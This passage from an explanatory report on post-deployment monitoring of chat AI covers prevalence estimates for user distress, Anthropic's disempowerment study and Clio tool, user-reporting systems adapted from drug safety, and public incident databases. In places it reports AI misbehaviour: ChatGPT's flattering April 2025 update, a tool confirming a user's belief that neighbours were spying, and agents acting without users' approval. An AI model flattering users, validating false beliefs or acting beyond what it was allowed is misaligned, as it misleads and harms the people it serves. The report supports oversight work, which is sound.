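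The provider can guard against this by having people label a fresh sample for every major version. When it changes the classifier or the definition, it should run the old and new ones on the same conversations to tell how much of any jump comes from the change in method. It can only do this if it still has the conversations. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use a different kind of data to look back over a year.

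Pinterest publishes each estimate with a confidence interval and alerts a staff member when the weekly change exceeds the smallest shift the system can reliably detect. Its measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so the logs provide information that the reports don't.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate estimates for three conditions.

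| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit indicators) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators, including suicidal ideation) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07% of them was 560,000 people. Each of the other two rates corresponds to 1.2 million people.

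One person can show signs of more than one condition, so adding the rates would count some people twice. The share of users with at least one of the three is between 0.15% and 0.37%. Later papers have blurred the categories. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) write in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that about 0.07% of weekly users show risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation". But 0.07% is OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania only, and its estimate for suicidal thoughts was more than twice as high.

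The rates don't count diagnoses, and they don't establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people in crisis use popular products too. Using these figures to make a national estimate, as some have done, requires further assumptions about who uses ChatGPT and how.

The figures are also uncertain, and OpenAI gave no sensitivity, specificity or margin of error for them. A classifier that wrongly flagged seven users in every 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.07% even if no user had the condition. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, that detecting enough cases means accepting some false positives, and that its future figures may not be comparable with these. A rise from 0.15% to 0.20% in a later report would therefore mean little unless OpenAI had applied the old and new methods to the same data.

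How often users are in distress and how well ChatGPT answers them are separate measures. OpenAI estimated that, in real traffic, undesired replies fell by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, 65% in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% in those showing emotional reliance, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies to hard cases and compared the new model with GPT-4o. They found 39% fewer undesired replies on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance.

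The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. If they had approved half the replies, two clinicians deciding at random would have agreed 50% of the time, so 71–77% would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If they had approved 80%, chance agreement would have been 68%, and the result would be only 3–9 percentage points above chance. These figures cover only judgements of ChatGPT's replies, so they do not measure how reliably clinicians, or OpenAI's classifiers, can recognise which users are at risk.

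In OpenAI's automated tests, 91% of the new model's replies about suicide and self-harm met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate that suicidal users face. The test is useful for comparing models, but measuring that rate requires a sample of real traffic.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

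Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment, which is less visible than suicidal intent. They consider people disempowered when their beliefs about reality are false, or when their value judgements or actions do not reflect their own values. In a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, they found severe potential to distort beliefs about reality in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. At the invented service, a rate of 0.076% would mean 38,000 conversations a week.

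As with sycophancy, the rate varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of the traffic.

"Potential" means that the conversation created an opportunity for disempowerment. The researchers compare it to a patient's reliance on a doctor, which gives the doctor power over the patient but does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interest. A severe rating for reality distortion is evidence about what the tool did, such as telling someone that their neighbours really were spying on them. It does not establish that the user believed the tool, acted on what it said or was harmed, or that they would have been better off without it. A severe rating for action distortion is weaker evidence of a fault,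 because it means the user handed many decisions to the tool, and some people may be content to do that.

The researchers therefore searched separately for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users expressed no regret. In 0.018%, users had followed Claude's advice in ways that did not reflect their values. Some had sent a romantic message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a tool's advice may never return to say so.

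The severe rates depend on a classifier that was checked against only a small sample. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model's rating matched exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. That is good evidence that the model can apply the scales, but too little to measure rare errors. After the small model had discarded most of the sample, 110,233 conversations remained, and about 1,140 of them would account for the 0.076%. If the larger model had wrongly rated just 1% of the remaining conversations as severe, it would have produced nearly that many. Most of its errors in the check were of one level, so many of the wrongly rated conversations would still have been moderately worrying. The researchers caution against treating their results as precise estimates.

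They also report that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this finding comes from the conversations that users had rated, not from the random sample, and it combines moderate and severe cases. Gomez and colleagues join the two results in one sentence, which makes it look as if severe cases in ordinary traffic had increased, although nobody has shown this.

The rise was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for several months, which a release alone would not explain. A shift towards riskier subjects does not fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. The rate can also rise without any increase in worrying conversations. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are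 worrying and a better model eliminates 300 complaints about failed tasks, the same 50 make up 7.1% of the ratings instead of 5%. The increase is therefore a reason to check whether worrying conversations have become more common overall, which Anthropic could do by repeating the December measurement each month on a random sample of ordinary traffic.

### Summaries that nobody had to ask for

A classifier finds only what its authors have thought of. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to look for unexpected patterns without having staff read conversations. It works in stages:

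- A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
- Software converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones together.
- Clio discards any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts.
- Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
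- A final model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Analysts see the summaries and the size of each group, and can move from broad subjects to narrower ones. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic has used Clio to find problems that single conversations would not reveal, such as a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. The company banned the accounts. Its staff also use Clio to watch for new patterns after launches and before major world events, and to find where existing safety classifiers flag too much or too little.

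Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They wrote their own questions and received only grouped results. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations, although earlier research had suggested they mostly kept such work for themselves. For anyone monitoring misplaced trust, this figure indicates how much is at stake when Claude is wrong.

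Grouped summaries are a poor way to measure how common a harm is, and Anthropic tells researchers not to use them for this. Its instructions to the model favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so the model may label a group "uncritical sycophancy" when Claude merely agreed with users. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. The 94% accuracy figure applies to the subjects of conversations, and the original tests did not cover judgements about the model's behaviour. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure rates, and grouped summaries to understand what those categories contain.

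The minimum group size protects privacy but can delay a warning. Suppose the invented service analyses 250,000 conversations a week and discards groups of fewer than 50. The medicine fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, so its group contains only 25 and is discarded. If a new version triples the rate, the group grows to 75 and can appear in the results. With a minimum of 100, it would still be discarded. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future outside studies, which is sensible for data it publishes, but an internal monitoring team may need a lower minimum.

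Google has developed a method with a stronger privacy guarantee than Clio's. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results hardly depend on any one conversation. In November 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. Under the privacy setting used, adding or removing one conversation could change the probability of any published statistic by only about 4%. The researchers never looked at an individual prompt or image. The guarantee holds even if a model fails to remove a name, whereas Clio relies on its models to remove names. But hiding the influence of any single conversation also hides harms that have appeared in only a handful, so the method is better for measuring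 broad trends than for detecting the first cases of something new.

### The privacy objection

People tell chat tools about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and many assume no human will see what they write. In September 2026, 404 Media's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed it also uses human review to improve its models. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users could imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

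The report describes contractors who rate and improve ChatGPT's replies, partly by making it less sycophantic, rather than monitor risk. Log analysis raises the same objection, because somebody has to read conversations to check whether a classifier works. If users who feel suicidal learn that strangers might read their words, some may stop mentioning it, and the measured rate of suicidal conversations would fall while the risk stayed the same.

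Sampling limits how many people are exposed. Checking 38,000 of the invented service's users would expose about one in 260. However, the weighted sample described earlier takes 5% of high-risk conversations and only 0.1% of the rest, so it mostly exposes people who are discussing the most painful things in their lives. A provider could use automated classification on the weighted sample and have people read only a small part of it.

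Once a classifier has passed its checks, the provider can track a rate using only totals, with much less need for anyone to read conversations. It can replace account names with temporary codes, count how many users meet the definition in a given week, and then delete the codes. It does not need a list of people at risk, which someone could leak or use for another purpose.

Researchers disagree about how well grouped summaries protect people's privacy. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the summaries from its pilot, and they could not identify any user. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that a local copy of Clio could leak private medical facts from artificial conversations despite its layers of protection, and argues that Anthropic's audit does not rule out such leaks. Providers should therefore treat summaries of sensitive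 conversations as confidential, even when they contain no names.

Access limits reduce the risk further, but they make mistakes harder to find. The outside teams in Anthropic's pilot never saw a conversation, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every group summary before handing it over. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had distorted them. An outside team could not have confirmed this without access to the conversations.

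Stein and colleagues suggest that users could donate their conversations for monitoring. Researchers could then read them, follow the same person over months and ask what happened afterwards, none of which is possible with anonymous totals. But donors may differ from other users. Someone with delusions about surveillance, for example, is unlikely to volunteer. The invented service could check for such differences by running the same classifier on donated conversations and on a random sample of its traffic. If it flagged 0.05% of the donated conversations and 0.15% of the random sample, the provider could use the donations to help explain the problem but not to estimate how common it is.

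## Finding patterns in reports from users

A conversation log doesn't record what happens after the conversation. If someone stops taking a medicine on a chat tool's advice and falls ill a week later, the log contains only the advice. The user, a relative or a doctor may know about the illness, but the provider will learn of it only if one of them reports it.

Reports also cover failures that nobody has built a classifier for. Grouped summaries such as Clio's can reveal unexpected subjects, but they describe all conversations, whereas each report describes an experience that somebody thought harmful. Some of the people affected never used the tool, so their objections would not appear in the provider's logs. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found Reddit posts by people worried that others, such as medical staff, were entering their personal details into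 AI tools without consent.

Public complaints helped to end ChatGPT's April 2025 update, which had made it flatter users, but this was partly luck. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that likes and reposts on Twitter roughly showed how many people had the same problem. Examples of the flattery spread easily there because it affected nearly everyone and made funny screenshots. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that seemed to come from long use of ChatGPT. Many of these had lasted for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. The public learned about them through individual magazine stories, which the researchers speculate made them easier to treat as isolated cases.

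### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a permanent system to do what Twitter did by accident. In this system, which they call aggregated individual reporting, people affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The table compares an existing vaccine reporting system, a hospital's feedback scheme for an AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments, and the researchers' hypothetical version for ChatGPT.

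| | VAERS, for US vaccines | AI note-taker at a hospital | ChatGPT (imagined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Two government agencies, the CDC and the FDA | The hospital system that uses the tool | OpenAI |
| Who reports | Patients, who may; manufacturers and health professionals, who must | Clinicians who use the tool | Any user |
| What a report contains | The vaccine, the reaction and the patient's demographic details | Comments, the tool's text and the clinician's edits | The conversation and comments |
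| What triggers action | A reaction appears in reports more often than expected | The same clinically important error recurs | Many reports describe dangerous behaviour |
| What happens next | Researchers investigate that vaccine and reaction | The hospital warns clinicians and the tool's developer | OpenAI restores the old model and reviews its tests |

A provider that runs its own reporting system can see which version a user had and can fix it, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. A charity or public body that runs one can apply pressure from outside, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain and may run out of money. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports about YouTube's recommendations through a browser extension and found that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had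 changed its algorithm as a result.

Someone has to look for patterns in the reports a system collects. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Outside researchers have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. VAERS staff, by contrast, continually check whether a reaction is unusually common across all the reports, and have discovered side effects that way.

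*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four decisions that designers of any reporting system must make: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the results. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, add that a system for AI must give people reasons to report, handle large numbers of reports and connect to government.

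The invented service could have a "report a problem" button that attaches the conversation and the model version to the report. A separate web form could take reports from relatives and doctors, and accept accounts of events over several weeks.

### How drug safety reads voluntary reports

Drug regulators rarely know how many people took a medicine and had no problem, so they cannot calculate its risk from reports alone. Instead they look for disproportionality, where a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) calls this the most common way to detect suspected reactions in reports about medicines already on the market.

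The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which the European Medicines Agency uses. For a chat tool, a model version can replace the drug, and a type of complaint can replace the reaction. Suppose the example service has received 20,000 reports, 2,000 of them about its newest version.

| | Tool urged the user to stop a medicine | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version | 24 | 1,976 | 2,000 |
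| Earlier versions | 72 | 17,928 | 18,000 |

proportional reporting ratio = (24 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (72 ÷ 18,000) = 1.2% ÷ 0.4% = 3

The medicine complaint is three times as common among reports about the newest version as among reports about earlier ones. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* lists the usual conditions for a signal as a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. If the version made no difference, about 9.6 of the 2,000 reports about the newest version would concern medicines. The actual number was 24, which gives a chi-squared of 22.5 using the formula in *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs*, a study of a rare drug reaction. The complaint therefore meets all three conditions.

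A ratio of 3 does not mean that the newest version causes three times as much harm, because the ratio can rise when other complaints fall. If an update fixed so many bugs that the service received only 667 reports about it, eight medicine complaints would also give a ratio of 3 and pass the other two conditions, even though eight is fewer than the 9.6 expected in the first example. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that such analyses cannot normally establish cause, measure how common a reaction is or rank drugs by risk. It also cites a review of 100 published studies, which found that many overstated their results.

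Reports of a side effect also rise after a newspaper article about it, because more patients notice it and more doctors report it, even if it has become no more common. A surge in one complaint can hide another, which is called masking. If another 2,000 users complain that the newest version is cold and unfriendly, the 24 medicine complaints become 0.6% of 4,000 reports, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the signal disappears.

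Analysts can check for masking by changing which reports they compare against. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, one drug accounted for 51.3% of the reports about ADHD medicines, so the researchers repeated their analysis against reports about all children's medicines. The invented service could leave out the complaints about coldness, which would return the ratio to 3.

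Evidence that these signals match real risks is encouraging but limited. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a comparison of 15 pairs of drugs and reactions, in which signals from reports correlated with relative risks from observational studies. However, the researchers chose pairs for which European regulators already had enough evidence to act, so the comparison provides little information about false alarms.

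### What carries over to chat tools

Researchers have already borrowed the idea for medical software. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* takes its name from Embi's 2021 term for monitoring the adverse effects of healthcare algorithms. The ratio is easy to transfer because it needs only reports sorted by product and problem.

Reports are harder to accumulate over time for a chat tool than for a drug. A pill has the same ingredients for decades, so regulators can collect reports on it for years, but the invented service replaces its model every month. A harm that produces two reports a month may never reach three cases for any one version, so the provider should also combine reports from versions that share a base model or a training method.

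The amount and type of use vary widely between users of chat tools. One user may ask a single question about a headache, while another talks to the same model for six hours a night with months of stored memories. Reports should therefore include length of use and the features involved. If complaints about delusions come mainly from very long conversations, an average over all users will hide the problem.

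In other ways a provider is better placed than a drug regulator. It knows how much each version was used, so it can calculate reports per million conversations as well as ratios between complaints. It can also replay a reported conversation 100 times on the old model and 100 times on the new one, whereas nobody can give a patient the same illness again and try another drug. If the new model gives the dangerous advice 30 times and the old one twice, the provider has good evidence about the cause within hours.

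Replaying works less well for harm that builds up over months. It also depends on recognising the cause, and people usually report what happened to them rather than what was wrong with the product. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* describes a similar problem in EudraVigilance, the European database of suspected drug reactions. Its algorithm, which looks for sudden rises in reports, detected 8 of 13 past safety concerns. These included every manufacturing defect, all found through reports of harm rather than of a faulty product. A bad model update resembles a bad batch of a drug, so a provider should expect users to report effects, such as "my brother has quit his job to save the world", without identifying the model's sycophancy as the cause.

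### Testing whether one group reports too often

Reports can also reveal that a tool harms some groups more than others. In Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, the researchers compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. They flag a group when

share of reports > β × share of users

where β is a number above 1 that the administrator chooses. Groups can be demographic, but they don't have to be. The researchers mention batches of a medicine, and a chat service could test languages, countries or features.

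Say that 10% of the invented service's users talk to it by voice, and the provider sets β at 1.75. It flags voice users if they send more than 17.5% of the reports about a given harm. They could exceed that limit because they suffer more harm or because they are quicker to complain, and the two effects multiply:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative tendency to report

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative tendency to report is the group's number of reports per case of harm divided by the average number. If the provider is confident that no group over-reports by a factor of more than 1.25, a flagged group's relative risk is at least

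1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4

Voice users therefore suffer the harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. If they might over-report by a factor of 1.75, that lower limit falls to 1, and the flag is no longer evidence of extra harm.

With further assumptions, the same test can put a lower limit on how common the harm is. In an example from Dai and colleagues, β is 1.5, unharmed members of a group report at the average rate for all users, and harmed members report at twice that rate. At least half the group must then have suffered harm.

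That example fits chat tools poorly because so few users report anything. If one in 10,000 users overall reports a problem, but one in 20 harmed users does, harmed users report at 500 times the average rate, and the lower limit drops from 50% to 0.1%. Relative risk is safer to infer because it requires no guess about how often harmed people report, only a limit on how much that rate differs between groups.

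### Why repeated checks need a different test

A group can exceed its limit by chance when there are few reports, so the provider needs a statistical test. To detect problems as soon as possible, it also needs to repeat the test as reports arrive. An ordinary test set to a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if it is run once, on a fixed number of reports. If an analyst repeats it every week on the growing total and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm within a year is roughly 30%. A sequential test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, α, however often the analyst runs it.

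Dai and colleagues tried three sequential tests and favoured one that works like gambling. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the group's share of reports is within its limit. After each report, the test updates the logarithm of the gambler's money:

new value = old value + ln(1 + λ × (x − β × share of users))

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. With λ at 1 and a limit of 17.5%, each report from a voice user multiplies the gambler's money by 1.825, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.825. If voice users send exactly 17.5% of the reports, the gambler's expected profit is zero.

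In a game with no expected profit, the chance of ever turning $1 into $400 is at most 1 in 400. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds no matter how long the game goes on. If the provider is testing 20 groups and wants the total chance of a false alarm to be at most 5%, each group can have only a 0.25% chance, or 1 in 400. The test therefore flags a group when the logarithm reaches

ln(number of groups ÷ α) = ln(20 ÷ 0.05) = 5.99

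If voice users actually send 35% of the reports, the gambler will reach $400 after about 70 reports. Testing 40 groups instead of 20 would take only about eight more reports. Group size matters much more. A group with 1% of users and 3.5% of reports is just as over-represented, but flagging it would take about 870 reports. The full method starts λ at 0 and adjusts the bet after each report, so it usually needs somewhat more reports than these figures.

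### Vaccine reports and simulated mortgage complaints

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set α at 0.1 and processed the reports in the order VAERS received them. The table shows when the betting test would have flagged two groups in 2021.

| β | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
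|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 reports, 23 March | 241 reports, 8 May |
| 2.5 | 69 reports, 28 March | 259 reports, 11 May |
| 3 | 80 reports, 5 April | 302 reports, 15 May |

US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May, which helps explain the later dates for boys. At the time, doctors were publishing individual cases, and the first study to use a database of reports did not break its results down by group. Later studies confirmed that young men were most affected. The researchers think their test might have found this with less data.

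However, they already knew which side effect to look for. They kept only the reports that mentioned myocarditis, reasoning that the early case studies would have drawn attention to it. An agency without that clue might have had to test 1,000 side effects in all 29 groups. The threshold would then rise from ln(290), or 5.7, to ln(290,000), or 12.6, slightly more than doubling the evidence required. That would probably have delayed the alert by weeks rather than prevented it.

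The comparison with vaccinated people also does not subtract background risk, and young men are more prone to myocarditis than most people even without a vaccine. A chat service would face the same difficulty if teenagers sent a large share of the reports about loneliness.

In their other experiment, the researchers deliberately included misleading reports. They took 2019 data on 183,000 people whose mortgage applications three large US lenders had denied, and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a denial as a harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. They simulated different patterns of complaint, with β at 1.2. When people with healthier finances were more likely to complain, the betting test needed 638 reports on average, and the first group it flagged had a relative risk of 1.70. When people with the weakest finances complained most, the test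 needed only 403 reports on average, and the first group it flagged still had a relative risk of 1.65.

In that unfavourable case, one group over-reported by a factor of 2.7. The formula gave no guarantee about relative risk, but the test still found groups that lenders had denied unusually often. A faster test, with β at 1.6, did worse on the same misleading complaints. It stopped after 271 reports and flagged groups whose relative risk averaged only 1.05.

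Setting β too high can also increase the number of reports a test needs. At 1.8, with the more honest complaints, the betting test needed more than 16,000. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low value and raising it to learn how severe the disparity is, which their method allows without new data.

### Reading social media as reports

Most people who have a bad experience with a chat tool never fill in a feedback form, but some post about it online. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks each post down into a few recognisable features, such as login problems or the use of ChatGPT as a therapist. Posts about therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, and the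 rise began soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

To find out when a monitoring team could have noticed growth in a feature's frequency, the researchers ran sequential tests for increases of more than 5%, using only the posts available on each date. The earliest alert for therapy came on 29 October 2024, nearly six months before the April 2025 update. OpenAI had already mentioned emotional reliance as a possible concern in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, so the alert would have been useful as evidence that emotional use was growing.

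The result depended on how well the software had learned to recognise posts about therapy. Features learned from the first 16 weeks of posts represented therapy too poorly to produce an alert. The October alert came from features that the system relearned in April 2024. Dai and colleagues also chose the therapy feature in hindsight. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have considered gratitude important.

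More posts about therapy do not necessarily mean more harm. Of the therapy posts that were not also about companionship, 20% told a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. The provider should respond to an alert like this one by examining therapy conversations, perhaps with a classifier run on its logs.

Users' posts don't measure how common a use is, because people tend to post about things that are new or that they feel strongly about. Posts about programming, for example, declined as it became routine. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the main kinds of complaint involved emotional support or attachment. OpenAI had estimated that such uses made up about 2% of messages. A provider that looked only at message counts would have underestimated how upset people would be.

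Rowe and colleagues searched much more widely. They chose the 1,000 Reddit forums with the highest proportions of posts about AI harms and collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026. Their pipeline then used a Gemini model at each step:

- It picked out about 575,000 posts that seemed to describe an AI harm.
- It recorded details such as who was affected and how serious the author thought the harm was, then wrote a short summary.
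- It extracted 1.6 million short descriptions of problems, merged similar ones and arranged the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
- It assigned each post to one or more of these.

The categories came from the posts rather than from experts, and some were missing from expert lists. About 8,500 posts expressed grief at losing an AI companion. These rose sharply in August 2025 and again in February 2026, when OpenAI permanently withdrew GPT-4o, and the effect was visible in the data within days. Posts about AI agents acting without their users' approval grew steeply in early 2026. User frustration was by far the largest category, applying to 45% of posts and including many ordinary complaints about software.

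Two researchers checked samples by hand at each stage.

| Step | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Finding AI harm posts | 70% of selected posts belonged; reported recall of 97% |
| Recording details | 80–100% correct for five of six details; 67% for who was using the tool |
| Summarising | 93% factually correct; 96% included the main harm |
| Assigning categories | 89% of assigned labels correct |

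The 97% recall (also called sensitivity) is probably too high. The researchers checked 50 posts that the model had selected and 50 that it had rejected, and found one miss among the rejected ones. But the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected. If 2% of all 5.1 million rejected posts were misses, the model missed about 100,000, and recall was nearer 80%. Because this estimate rests on a single miss, recall could be well below 80%. Probably about 170,000 of the selected posts do not describe an AI harm.

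The choice of forums may also exaggerate growth. Rowe and colleagues selected them for the amount of discussion about AI harms in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study. Forums where that discussion peaked earlier were less likely to qualify.

Relying on Reddit leaves other gaps, because its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The pipeline left out comments, and the researchers did not systematically test it in languages other than English. Posts also contain little about harm to society as a whole. The researchers' categories fully covered 13 of the 24 in an expert list from MIT, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power. The researchers describe the method as a way to find problems that deserve closer study, and it is well suited to that. However, it has no test like the one on the ChatGPT forum to separate a real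 change from ordinary variation.

### Bias, coordinated reports and unknown user numbers

People who report problems are not typical of users, as critics point out, and the most serious consequence is that harm to some groups can go undetected. If a group suffers twice the average harm but reports each case half as often, its share of the reports will match its share of the users, and a test that compares the two shares won't flag it. People who write in a second language, or who don't know that the tool gave them bad advice, could easily be such a group.

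A provider can measure part of this bias by comparing reports with logs. Suppose a classifier run on random samples finds that the tool urges users to stop taking a medicine in 1,000 conversations a week with voice users and 4,000 with other users. If the provider receives 20 reports from voice users and 40 from the others, voice users report 2% of cases, compared with 1.2% for all users. Because voice users report at 1.67 times the average rate, the provider needs a β of 2.33 to conclude that their relative risk is at least 1.4. This comparison works only for harms that leave a trace in the conversation. For other harms, the provider could survey a random sample of users and ask whether they had a problem and whether they reported it.

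Coordinated reports are a more direct threat. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people might "review bomb" a reporting system, as they do with films and games. The sequential tests assume that reports arrive independently. In the voice example, ten reports in a row from people claiming to use voice would turn $1 into more than $400 and set off the alarm. Many complaints from other users could instead hide a real problem with voice.

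The provider can reject reports that do not match a real conversation, count only one report per account and look for copied text. But some coordinated complaints are sincere, so it should not discard a report just because a campaign encouraged it. Replaying the attached conversations would show whether the fault is real. Outsiders who read social media have weaker defences against false reports. On the ChatGPT forum, the typical author posted once in three years, and only 32 of 89,346 authors posted more than 50 times. A few prolific accounts are therefore unlikely to have produced the trends, but one person can run many accounts.

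The third objection is that nobody outside the company knows how many people use the tool or who they are. The proportional reporting ratio avoids this problem by comparing reports with other reports, but Dai, Gradu and colleagues' test needs each group's share of users. A provider knows the shares for languages and features but may have to estimate them for age or ethnicity, and a small error can change the result noticeably. If voice users are 12% of users rather than 10%, their 17.5% of the reports is only 1.46 times their share of users, and the minimum relative risk falls from 1.4 to 1.17.

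Researchers who use Reddit have no such figures, so they track each subject's share of posts. This prevents a busy month from looking like a rise in every problem. But as with the rated Claude conversations, a share can change because of unrelated posts, such as many complaints about an outage, so researchers should also check the number of posts.

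## What public incident databases can and cannot show

Public incident databases collect harms that have already reached a newspaper, a court or a regulator. They hold far fewer cases than Reddit or a provider's own feedback form, but each case has been checked in some way against a definition, and anyone can read the evidence. They also let a provider learn from failures at other companies, whose logs it cannot see.

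### How three databases work

The Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database relies on human editors, who follow the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically applies the organisation's definitions to news reports (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). MIT's AI Incident Tracker adds classifications to the AI Incident Database's entries, including the severity ratings described in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*.

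| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where entries come from | Documents submitted by the public and experts | News articles from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 a day | The AI Incident Database |
| Who or what classifies them | Human editors | OpenAI language models | A language-model pipeline run by the company Arcola AI |
| Duplicates | Editors attach new documents to the existing incident | A model compares each new event with the 10 most similar ones | Same as the AI Incident Database |
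| Stories about many people | One incident, separate incidents, or neither, depending on the detail | Often one incident | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| Size | Entry numbers up to at least 1,783 by late November 2026 | About 10 or 30 additions a day (its description gives both) | Same as the AI Incident Database |

An entry in the AI Incident Database requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The system must also have been a cause, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. A chatbot's wrong answer doesn't normally qualify if nobody relied on it. Atherton and McGregor stress that entries record public allegations, and that inclusion is not a ruling on whether they are true.

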